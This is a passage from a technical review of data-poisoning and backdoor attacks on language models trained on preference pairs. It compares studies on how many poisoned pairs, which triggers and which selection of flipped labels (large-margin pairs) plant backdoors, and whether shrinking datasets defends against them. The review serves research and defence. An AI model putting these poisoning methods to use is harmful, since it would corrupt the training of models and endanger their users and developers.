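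Kusaka and colleagues applied the method to an attack that makes answers longer by flipping 5% of the labels, and trained three language models with DPO. The method reduced the number of flips by 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 160,800 pairs, and by 8% to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907 pairs. It gave no reduction on a collection of 3,820 pairs, because the models had more features than there were training pairs. Using fewer flips weakened the attack on HH-RLHF. In the smallest model, the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack stayed about as strong in two models and became stronger in the third.

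In their simulations, attackers began to need fewer poisoned pairs when the dataset had about five pairs per feature. A random tenth of HH-RLHF would contain about 16,000 pairs, fewer than four per feature for a model with 4,096 features, so shrinking the dataset that far would probably remove this advantage. But an attacker who loses a 30% reduction in the pairs needed is still far ahead if the poisoned share of the dataset rises tenfold.

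The theory behind the method assumes that the attacker knows the features, that training finds the exact optimum, and that labels can take any value between 0 and 1, as if many people had voted on each pair. Fully training a language model also changes the features. For that case, Kusaka and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of flips an attack needs, but they consider it too pessimistic for the developer because it allows for features convenient to the attacker that may not exist. In experiments, the method still reduced the number of flips needed in fully trained models, but this does not follow from the theorem.

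Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) make a broader claim about dataset size in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. Suppose the most efficient learning method needs $s$ clean examples to classify a particular input correctly with some fixed probability. They conjecture that in a training set of $n$ examples, no defence can tolerate more than about $n/s$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Beyond that, an attacker could reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of guessing. The intuition is that a random sample of $s$ examples would then be expected to contain a poisoned one, so the learner could no longer count on getting enough clean examples.

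They proved the conjecture in three simple settings. In the first, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to learn the names of $k$ groups. This takes on the order of $k$ examples, and an attacker can ruin it by changing about $1/k$ of the examples, roughly the size of one group. In the second, there are $m$ unrelated inputs and the learner can only memorise. It needs on the order of $m$ examples before the relevant input is likely to turn up, and the attacker only has to corrupt the copies of that input, about $1/m$ of the examples. This resembles the attack on questions about one medicine. In the third, there are $k$ classes, each with examples scattered around its own centre in a bell-shaped pattern. The more nearly equal the input's distances to its two nearest centres, the more examples the learner needs and the less poison it can tolerate.

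Applied loosely to preferences, the conjecture implies that the tolerable poison rate depends on the task, so the tolerable number of poisoned pairs grows in proportion to the dataset. If 1,000 clean pairs were enough to learn some judgement, a dataset of 60,000 pairs could tolerate about 60 poisoned ones, and a dataset of 6,000 about six. Random subsampling would leave the poison rate unchanged on average, but discarding only clean pairs would push it toward the limit.

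If a selector kept 6,000 pairs that were as informative as 60,000 random ones, $s$ might fall along with $n$ and leave the ratio unchanged. But the conjecture assumes random samples from the true distribution, and selected pairs are not random. It also assumes the attacker knows that distribution and can delete clean examples as well as add poisoned ones, and it excludes learners that ignore the training data or favour particular labels. Finally, it concerns classification, where each input has one most likely label, while a language model trained on preferences has to choose among countless possible responses, many of them acceptable.

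## Experiments that poison preference data at a fixed dataset size

In experiments on real models, attacks have needed between about 90 and more than 10,000 poisoned preference pairs. Most of that variation seems to come from the attacker's goal, whether the behaviour had a trigger, which pairs the attacker corrupted and which model the developer trained. Researchers usually corrupt a small share of a preference dataset, train a model on it and measure the damage, then repeat with a larger share while keeping the dataset the same size. The results in this section come from preference training, apart from a few comparisons with supervised fine-tuning.

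### Early attacks on human feedback

In an early backdoor attack by Rando and Tramèr, a malicious annotator adds a trigger to the prompt and marks the more harmful response as better. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with RLHF, this attacker had to poison at least 4% of the data to get harmful behaviour from the finished model. Both papers used the same part of Anthropic's collection, which has 42,537 pairs, so 4% is about 1,700 pairs.

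In their untriggered attack, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 2,000 poisoned pairs to about 44,000 from Anthropic's collection and 3,500 to 349,000 from a Stanford one. On the Anthropic data, in 88% of comparisons, the poisoned reward models scored a response that mentioned the attacker's target in the intended tone above the one people had originally chosen, compared with 22% for reward models trained on clean data. On the Stanford data, the figures were 90% and 65%. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs stayed at about 72%, so a developer who checked only that would not have noticed the attack.

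Baumgärtner and colleagues then tested whether the language model learned to produce these mentions. For each prompt, they generated 32 responses with the model and trained it on the one that the reward model scored highest. They did this three times. By the end, 18 of the 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset had produced mentions of the target in the intended tone on at least 10% of test prompts. Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. On the Anthropic data, all six favourable attacks ended above 99%, while the six unfavourable ones ended between 0.6% and 75%. Each attack used 2,000 poisoned pairs.

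Baumgärtner and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data. On the Anthropic data, halving the poison from 2,000 pairs to 1,000 barely changed how often the reward model preferred the poisoned response, from 88% to 86%, but made the model much worse at distinguishing tone. It preferred an ordinary response to a mention in the wrong tone only 21% of the time, down from 79%. On the Stanford data, cutting the poison from 3,500 pairs to 2,000 lowered the preference for poisoned responses from 90% to 79%. In the main experiments, with one exception, the language model learned the behaviour only if the reward model preferred poisoned responses at least 83% of the time. Several of the attacks would therefore probably have failed with the smaller amount of poison, though the researchers did not train language models to test this.

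The attack that succeeded with the smallest share of poisoned data had a very narrow goal. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can only flip labels and wants a reward model to score one response above the others. The best methods flipped pairs whose rejected response resembled the target. In a dataset of 30,000 pairs about harmful answers, flipping 0.3% of the labels (about 90, if the whole dataset was used for training) was enough for a 100% success rate. The target was the response that a clean reward model had scored lowest, so this was the hardest case available.

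This result reflects the collection more than language models in general. Wu and colleagues explain that the collection contains comparisons among a fairly limited set of prompts and responses, many of them identical, so the attacker can find plenty of pairs that bear directly on the target. Those 90 flips may have been a large share of the relevant pairs. The language-model experiment was also run only once. In simulated robot-control tasks, where they ran each experiment five times, flipping 10% of the labels gave a success rate of about 90% in one environment and just over 50% in two others.

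The attack carried over to RLHF. Without an attack, the language model picked a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. The attack's success rate for that response was 93% with 1% of labels flipped, 93.5% with 3% and 99% with 5%. If all 30,000 pairs were used, these rates correspond to 300, 900 and 1,500 flips. Going from 1% to 3% raised the success rate by only 0.5 percentage points because it was already near its maximum.

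### Choosing which pairs to flip

An attacker who knows which pairs to flip can succeed with far fewer. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this with DPO on three language models of about 7 billion parameters. Their backdoor attack adds a trigger to the end of a prompt and swaps the pair's two responses. They chose the pairs either at random or by margin. To choose by margin, they trained a copy of the model on clean data and poisoned the pairs it ranked most confidently.

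GPT-4 rated the responses to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). The ratings for Llama 2 were as follows.

| Poison rate | Poison count | Random pairs, 2 passes | Chosen pairs, 2 passes | Random pairs, 5 passes | Chosen pairs, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 42 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | about 212 | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
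| 1% | about 425 | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five passes through the data, 212 selected pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones, but after two passes they had done almost none. The harm therefore depends on the number of passes as well as the number of poisoned pairs. This would be expected if total exposure to poisoned examples matters, since five passes over 212 pairs show the model a poisoned example more than 1,000 times. Forty-two pairs were too few even with five passes.

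The headline figure of 0.5% slightly overstates the attack's efficiency. Pathmanathan and colleagues also measured harm with a reward model trained on clean data. On Llama 2, after five passes, poisoning 212 chosen pairs (0.5%) gave a harm score of 2.46, compared with 3.02 for 4% random poisoning and 4.26 for 5%. On Mistral and Gemma, 0.5% fell clearly short of 4% random poisoning, and it took about 1%, or 425 pairs, to match or nearly match it. In all three models, choosing the pairs well still cut the number needed by a factor of at least about four.

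The log-linear theory suggests why large margins are a good guide to which pairs to flip. In that theory, a pair's margin depends on how far its feature difference points in the direction that clean training moves the model. Pairs with large margins therefore tend to have large differences in that direction, and flipping them pushes the model the opposite way. A random sample includes many pairs whose two responses hardly differ, and flipping those has little effect on the model. Choosing pairs by the direction of their gradients worked better than choosing at random but not better than choosing by margin, and spreading the poisoned pairs over more topics did not help.

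Rando and Tramèr tried a similar method in RLHF, poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in reward, and found no benefit. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF is protected against carefully chosen poison because it trains a reward model before it applies reinforcement learning. When they poisoned pairs at random, RLHF was no more resistant than DPO, and attacks on both succeeded with about 4% to 5% of the data poisoned.

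To choose pairs this way, the attacker needs the whole dataset and a copy of the developer's model. An attacker who guessed the wrong model would lose much of the advantage, because the best pairs differ from model to model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

Without a trigger, the attack became impractical. On Mistral, flipping the best-chosen 25% of labels, about 10,600 pairs, had roughly the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Labels flipped at random half the time carry no signal, so this amounts to erasing the safety training. Even randomly chosen backdoor pairs were considerably more effective. This fits the argument that clean pairs counteract an attack on ordinary answers much more than they counteract a backdoor.

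### The same dose in 22 models

Fu and colleagues found that the same number and proportion of poisoned pairs had very different effects on different models. In their content-injection attack, they poisoned 3% of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs, or 4,824 pairs. They measured success as the percentage-point rise in how often the model mentioned the attacker's target when the trigger was present. Averaged over four targets, this rise ranged from 0.67 points in Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 points in Qwen-1.5-14B.

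Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, attack success rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi family, the larger model was more resistant, though neither was very vulnerable.

The other attack, alignment deterioration, poisoned 3,098 of the 61,966 pairs (5%) in a different dataset. With the trigger present, helpfulness ratings fell by 21 to 58 points, from clean scores of 41 to 65. Honesty ratings fell by at most 12 points, and by less than 1 in several models. The damage therefore depended heavily on which behaviour was targeted, even with the same number of poisoned pairs.

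The choice of trigger also affected the results. When the trigger was an ordinary short question, Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla only 5.6 points more often. When it was an out-of-place word, the increase was 96.6 points, again with 4,824 poisoned pairs. A common polite word was about as ineffective as the question. One likely reason is that a common word appears in many clean prompts, which train the model to respond to it normally. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation and observed only that triggers that don't fit their context tend to work better.

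They then varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5%, or from about 16 pairs to about 8,000, and reported a log-linear relation:

$$\log f = a\,r + b$$

Here $f$ is the share of triggered responses that mention the target, $r$ is the poison rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each model and target. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, $a$ is 143 and $b$ is −7.41, so each additional percentage point of poison, about 1,600 pairs, multiplies $f$ by 4.2. For Phi-2, a smaller model, the factor is 2.6.

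The equation from Fu and colleagues implies that poison changes a model's behaviour substantially only at rates of several percent, which is nearly the opposite of their conclusion that even a tiny amount can do so. The curve is exponential, so it is almost flat at low poison rates. With these constants, a rate of 0.1%, about 160 pairs, would raise mentions of Tesla from 0.060% of responses to 0.070%.

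The equation also fails at high frequencies, because it can predict values above 100%. For mentions of Trump by Llama-3-8B, it predicts 189% at a poison rate of 3%, but the measured frequency was about 86%. For mentions of Tesla by Qwen-1.5-14B, it predicts 6.5% at the same rate, but the measured frequency was 65%. The accompanying plot has logarithmic scales on both axes, which would make a power law, a different equation, look like a straight line. The safest conclusion is that the attacks became more effective as the poison rate rose, often suddenly, and that the exact curve is unknown.

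Longer training did not make a failed attack succeed. Fu and colleagues trained Yi-1.5-9B, the most resistant model, for up to five passes. Mentions of the target rose by less than 10 points, and not steadily, even though five passes contain about 24,000 poisoned examples. About 1,000 poisoned examples had a far stronger effect on Llama 2 in the experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues, so the total number of poisoned examples cannot fully explain whether an attack works.

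### Why random mistakes do less damage

Reward models can tolerate many random label flips. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped labels within Anthropic's full set of 160,800 training pairs and measured the average margin on clean test pairs. Halving that margin required flipping 16% of the training pairs (about 26,000) for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% (about 52,000) for one with 2 billion.

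As a rough guide, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that if the better response leads by 2, randomly swapping about 20% of the labels halves the estimated lead. The figure rises to a maximum of 25% for very small leads. The smaller model's 16% is in line with this. The larger model's 33% is above the maximum, so something besides the averaging of labels must have contributed. Wu suggests the model's greater capacity.

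Test accuracy didn't reflect most of the damage. With 10% of the labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by just 0.9 percentage points, but it ranked 11% of those pairs in the opposite order from a model trained on clean labels. The errors also didn't completely cancel out, as the correlation between response length and reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at a 30% flip rate. Wu also used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than chance, even though the reward model's scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

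Anyone able to tamper with recorded choices could probably flip many labels before an annotator complained. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses, and on some trials the next page showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they preferred it. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of 200 cases, and some wrote detailed praise of the response they had rejected.

Chosen flips all push the model the same way, while random flips largely cancel and only weaken the original signal. This is the main reason 90 chosen flips can succeed completely while 26,000 random ones only halve a margin. If a share $s$ of the labels is flipped at random, the average push on the model at the start of training is multiplied by $1-2s$, so flipping 1% of labels at random weakens the signal by about 2%.

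The two results are also based on different measures. Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised the rank of one response, and their attacks barely affected accuracy elsewhere. Wu measured the average margin over thousands of unrelated pairs, which no attack on a single response could halve. The comparison by Pathmanathan and colleagues is fairer because it keeps the goal fixed. They picked the "random" pairs at random, but every poisoned prompt had the same trigger and every flip rewarded the worse response, so the flips still shifted the model in the same direction. This is probably why flipping 4% of pairs this way could plant a backdoor, while four times as many scattered errors only halved a reward margin.

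Wu also flipped 30% of the labels, about 48,000, choosing pairs by margin. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, whereas flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, large-margin flips reversed the ranking of 23% of test pairs and small-margin flips reversed 40%. Wu argues that reward models learn most from small-margin pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that large-margin pairs were the ones worth flipping, and the log-linear theory supports their finding.

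One experiment trained a reward model, flipped nearly a third of the labels and measured overall ranking, while the other mostly used DPO with a few hundred to a few thousand flips and a trigger. The trigger cannot fully explain the disagreement, because large-margin flips also worked better than random ones in the attack without a trigger. Neither paper tested the other's setting, so the disagreement remains unresolved, and it matters for any developer whose selector ranks pairs by margin.

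### Poison at more than one stage

Preference training is often harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built poisoned training data that also ra
ises a model's score on a popular benchmark, which gives developers a reason to use it. With 2% to 10% of the supervised fine-tuning data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered test inputs in all 30 configurations. When they tried the attack with DPO, it worked on at most 30%. They ran each configuration only once, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance alone.

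The models in the DPO test learned the poisoned preferences, but their responses to new prompts didn't often reflect them. Wu and colleagues think this may be because DPO optimizes only relative preference. For example, if training raises the probability of the attacker's response from one in a billion to one in a million and leaves the probability of the rejected response unchanged, the DPO margin grows by 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but the model will still almost never write the attacker's response. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raises the probability of the response itself.

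Fu and colleagues found the same pattern. When they moved the content-injection attack from preference training to supervised fine-tuning, average success rose from 3.6 points to 86.4 in Phi-2, from 42.5 to 95.3 in Llama-3-8B, and from 81.9 to 96.7 in Qwen-1.5-14B. The gap between the most and least affected models shrank from 78.3 points to 10.3. Poisoning results from supervised fine-tuning therefore probably overstate the effect of similar data in DPO, particularly for a model like Phi-2.

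A public collection can also supply the data for both supervised fine-tuning and reward model training, as in the attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues. Fine-tuning on the poisoned responses taught the language model to mention the target occasionally, and training on the poisoned pairs taught the reward model to pick out those mentions. When a clean reward model chose among the poisoned language model's responses, it rarely picked one that mentioned the target unless most of them did. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would need a target that the clean language model already mentions in more than about 5% of its responses.

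As a defence, they suggest getting the data for the two stages from different sources. For the same reason, if a developer has already used the chosen responses from the full collection for supervised fine-tuning, trimming only the preference data before reward training leaves the earlier poison in place.

### Count and rate rise together

Converting the percentages to counts shows how little the experiments have in common.

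| Experiment | Pairs in the collection | Poison rate | Poison count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, chosen flips | 30,000 | 0.3% | about 90 | Reward model puts one target response on top |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, chosen flips with a trigger, Llama 2 | 42,537 | 0.5% | about 212 | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5 after five passes |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, chosen flips without a trigger, Mistral | 42,537 | 25% | about 10,600 | About the same as flipping half the labels at random |
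| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Anthropic data | 44,000 | 4.6% | 2,000 | Reward model prefers poisoned responses 88% of the time |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Stanford data | 349,000 | 1% | 3,500 | Reward model prefers poisoned responses 90% of the time |
| Fu and colleagues, content injection | 160,800 | 3% | 4,824 | Mentions of the target rise by 0.7 to 82 points |
| Wu, random flips | 160,800 | 16% to 33% | 26,000 to 52,000 | Average reward margin halves |

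These experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from that of the poisoning rate, because doubling one doubles the other when the dataset size is fixed. For example, 212 selected flips worked on Llama 2. If the rate is what matters, about 21 would work in a dataset a tenth as large, but if the number is what matters, the attacker would still need 212. The results of Pathmanathan and colleagues fit both predictions equally well. Discarding clean pairs would make the attack more effective under the first prediction but not under the second.

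Baumgärtner and colleagues come closest to a test, with two poisoned datasets of different sizes. The poison rate was more than four times as high in the smaller dataset, from Anthropic, as in the larger one, from Stanford, but the numbers of poisoned examples differed by less than a factor of two. The resulting reward models preferred the poisoned responses at similar rates, 88% and 90%. This could mean that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but the attack on the Stanford data also needed a much smaller increase to reach that level. Clean reward models already preferred the poisoned responses 65% of the time on the Stanford data, compared with 22% on the Anthropic data.

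## Experiments that change the amount of clean data

To separate the effect of the poison count from that of the poison rate, an experimenter has to fix the number of poisoned examples and vary the number of clean ones. Two groups have done this for ordinary backdoors in language models, and the amount of clean data made little difference. In one test, roughly the same number of poisoned examples was enough to implant the backdoor whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But these experiments used pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and nobody appears to have run the equivalent on preference pairs. Attacks that aim to lower a model's general accuracy may also behave differently from backdoors.

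### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiment of this kind in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest got over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

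The measure of success was how much the trigger increased the perplexity of a model's output. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack succeeded at poisoning rates that differed by a factor of about 20.

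Model size is a confounder because larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden a real dilution effect. Souly and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well. This control covers only a fourfold range of clean data, so how to interpret the twentyfold comparison still depends partly on how much model size helps the attacker.

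In a second set of experiments, the researchers used the same model throughout. They resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. They also started from three points in the model's original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and used the same learning rate each time. Four batches of entirely poisoned text were enough to teach the switch in all three cases.

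### Fine-tuning on 1,000 to 100,000 examples

Fine-tuning is closer than pretraining to preference training, since it starts from a finished model and uses far less data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded.

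The training data in this test contained harmless requests, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, which were harmful requests with the trigger and a compliant answer. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples, so only the number of harmless requests varied. The result shows that unrelated clean data do not dilute a backdoor, but the test did not examine whether a hundred times as many refusals would.

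A test on GPT-3.5-turbo fills part of this gap. The backdoor was again a switch to German, and every clean example was a question answered in English, the behaviour the attacker wanted to override. The researchers used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is a poison rate of 5% to 9% in the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% in the largest. The researchers ran most settings only once or twice, so they could easily have missed small differences between the three sizes.

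They also searched by computer for a simple formula that fits these results, and found

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{Q}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $Q$ the poison count. The constants are rounded, and taken literally they put the 80% mark at about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000, which is below the measured range. The formula is more useful for how slowly the required count grows. By this formula, a dataset of 100,000 needs only about 17% more poisoned examples than one of 1,000 to reach 80%, and one of 60,000 needs about 7% more than one of 6,000. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

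In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an extra harmful command. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when the dataset was so small that 750 would have been almost half of it. It became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the poison rate was not consistently related to success. Near the threshold, chance strongly affected the results. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training losses but attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

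The number of poisoned examples needed varies between attacks, even if it stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data changes. The threshold was 50 to 90 examples for switching language and 750 to 1,000 for the harmful command, though the training set-ups also differed.

### What moves the threshold

Lowering the learning rate raised the number of poisoned examples an attack needed much more than adding 99,000 clean examples did. In datasets of 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value, and the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. A lower learning rate also slows the learning the developer wants.

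In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into batches. The researchers tested poisoned batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and that a second poisoned example in the same batch adds less than one in a new batch. If so, a selector that concentrates the poison would make it slightly less effective, but the effect appeared only when batches contained a lot of poison.

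The order of the data also mattered. Poison spread evenly through fine-tuning worked best. When all the poison came first, the clean data that followed gradually removed the backdoor, and almost nothing was left after 100,000 clean examples. When all the poison came last, 100 poisoned examples were enough but 20 were not, although 20 had been enough at the start. The attack needed less poison at the end when the dataset had 1,000 examples in total instead of 10,000. A small clean dataset does help an attacker in this case, which resembles that of a developer who trains on a small selected set and later adds unscreened pairs from users. The advantage largely disappeared when the learning rate fell towards zero during training, because the last examples then hardly changed the model.

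Later training that targeted the bad behaviour was far more efficient than training on ordinary clean data. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5-turbo models with the language backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. However, the developer has to know roughly what the backdoor does to choose these examples.

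### Clean data that strengthen a backdoor

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model instructed to answer in German. The prompts contained a trigger, but the lists contained no German. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists without the trigger, the model answered in German on 72% of test prompts with the trigger. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still gave 0%, so the extra training time did not cause the effect.

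A similar effect appeared with 600 examples that gave outdated names for birds. Training on these alone made the model answer like someone from the 19th century in at most 10% of responses to the trigger. Adding 20,000 clean examples that gave current bird names raised the share to 72–77% in two models. General instruction data did not have this effect in either experiment.

Their explanation is that the trigger and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model has no reason to connect the unusual behaviour with the trigger. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger supply the contrast. In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

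$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, which Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, the formula gives the following results for different ways of shrinking the data.

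| Training data | Poisoned examples | Clean examples | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| Random tenth | 500 | 10,000 | 0.24 |
| All poison, a tenth of the clean data | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.69 |
| All poison, no clean data | 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |

In the experiments, the same poison rate could produce a strong backdoor in a large dataset and none in a small one, which agrees with the second row at least in direction. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned ones had some effect and 400 had none.

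These experiments don't justify removing clean data as a general defence. Their poisoned examples only hinted at the behaviour, whereas most backdoor attacks show the model exactly what to do, as does a preference pair with a trigger and a swapped label. Clarke and colleagues note that models learned such direct attacks from poison alone in the earlier studies that tested this. Too much clean data weakened even the number-list backdoor when the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum. With 500 poisoned lists, the success rate was between 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists but at most 2% with 200,000, when most batches contained no poison.

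For direct attacks, clean data mainly keep the backdoor hidden. Pallakonda and colleagues found that when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 misbehaved that rarely. A developer who removed nearly all the clean data could end up with a model that misbehaves in normal use, which is harmful but makes the backdoor much easier to notice.

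### What a near-constant count means for shrinking

A random tenth of the earlier pool of 60,000 pairs, 300 of them poisoned, contains about 30 poisoned pairs. If these results carry over to preference pairs, the table shows the expected results at three possible thresholds. The thresholds of 20 and 90 are the extremes from the learning-rate test on GPT-3.5-turbo, and 750 is the count below which the harmful-command backdoor never took hold.

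| Training data | Poison count | Threshold of 20 | Threshold of 90 | Threshold of 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 300 | Works | Works | Fails |
| Random 6,000 | about 30 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Selected 6,000, four poisoned pairs in five dropped | 60 | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Selected 6,000, all poison kept | 300 | Works | Works | Fails |

Random subsampling defeats the backdoor only if the threshold lies between the numbers of poisoned pairs before and after subsampling. At a threshold of 90, the developer is almost certain to be safe, since fewer than one random draw in a thousand would contain 50 or more poisoned pairs. At a threshold of 20, the attacker planted enough pairs that the backdoor would very likely survive losing nine in ten of them.

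Removing only clean pairs raises the poison rate tenfold but changes none of the outcomes in the table. If the fitted formula holds, this removal lowers the required count by about 7%, which would turn failure into success only for an attack that needed between 300 and roughly 320 pairs in the full pool. The enrichment factor is therefore a poor measure of a backdoor's danger. A selector that drops four in five poisoned pairs doubles the poison rate but still weakens the attack. The retention rate and the number of poisoned pairs in the pool are, together, a better measure.

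All this assumes a fixed number of passes through the data, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, where the model saw each example once. If the number of steps is fixed instead, most of the protection from random subsampling may disappear. Clarke and colleagues compared one pass over 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists with ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists. Both took almost the same number of steps, and the attack succeeded 84% of the time in the first case and 72% to 77% in the second. Repeated examples were therefore nearly as effective as new ones. This may not hold for only 30 pairs, but a developer who wants subsampling to protect against poisoning should also shorten training.

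### Attacks on general accuracy

Work on image classifiers seems to contradict the idea of a constant poison count. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) studied attacks that try to make a classifier worse at everything. They ran two existing attacks on a model that tells handwritten ones from sevens, keeping the poison rate at 3% while increasing the number of training images. Both attacks became less effective as the dataset grew, even though the poison count grew with it.

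They saw the same thing when they tried one of these attacks on a larger dataset. Earlier researchers had reported that it worked on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, where 3% is 30 images. On the full collection, 3% is more than 1,000 images, but the attack lowered accuracy by only 0.37 percentage points for a simple neural network and 0.09 for a convolutional network, a type designed for images.

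These results and those of Souly and colleagues suggest opposite effects for random subsampling. A random tenth of a poisoned dataset has the same poison rate but a tenth as many poisoned examples. The backdoor experiments suggest that this would weaken the attack, while the digit experiments suggest that it would strengthen it, because a smaller dataset is easier to damage at the same poison rate.

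These results probably don't conflict, because clean images counteract an attack on general accuracy but do little against a rare trigger. That explains why the poisoning rate should matter for attacks on general accuracy, but not why the attacks weakened as the dataset grew when the rate stayed the same. One plausible reason is that a model trained on few images makes less confident predictions, so each poisoned image does more harm.

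Weak attack methods also explain part of the apparent safety of large datasets. Older attacks construct poisoned images one by one, which is very slow when there are many. One such attack took 239 hours for the simple network and 2,153 for the convolutional one. Lu and colleagues designed an attack that produces all the images together, and at the same 3% poisoning rate it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the simple network and 1.1 on the convolutional one. The damage was still small, and these were image classifiers with far fewer possible outputs than a language model.

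An attack on a language model's everyday answers is more like these attacks than a backdoor is. Random subsampling therefore probably wouldn't weaken it much, and removing only clean pairs should strengthen it.

### The missing experiment on preference pairs

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have held the number of poisoned preference pairs fixed while varying the number of clean ones. It is therefore unknown how many poisoned pairs an attack needs, or whether that number stays constant as the dataset grows. Studies usually fix the number of clean pairs and vary the number of poisoned ones. In *DPOison-VL*, for example, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. They made invisible changes to the images in some preference pairs, kept 12,283 clean pairs throughout, and varied the poison rate from 1% to 8%, or from about 120 pairs to about 980. At 2%, or about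 250 pairs, the attack's success rate reached 98% in the best case. Jian and Yang also derive a condition under which the attack must succeed, stated as a minimum ratio of poisoned to clean pairs. But their derivation assumes that the number of training steps doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, and this assumption guarantees that the poison rate matters.

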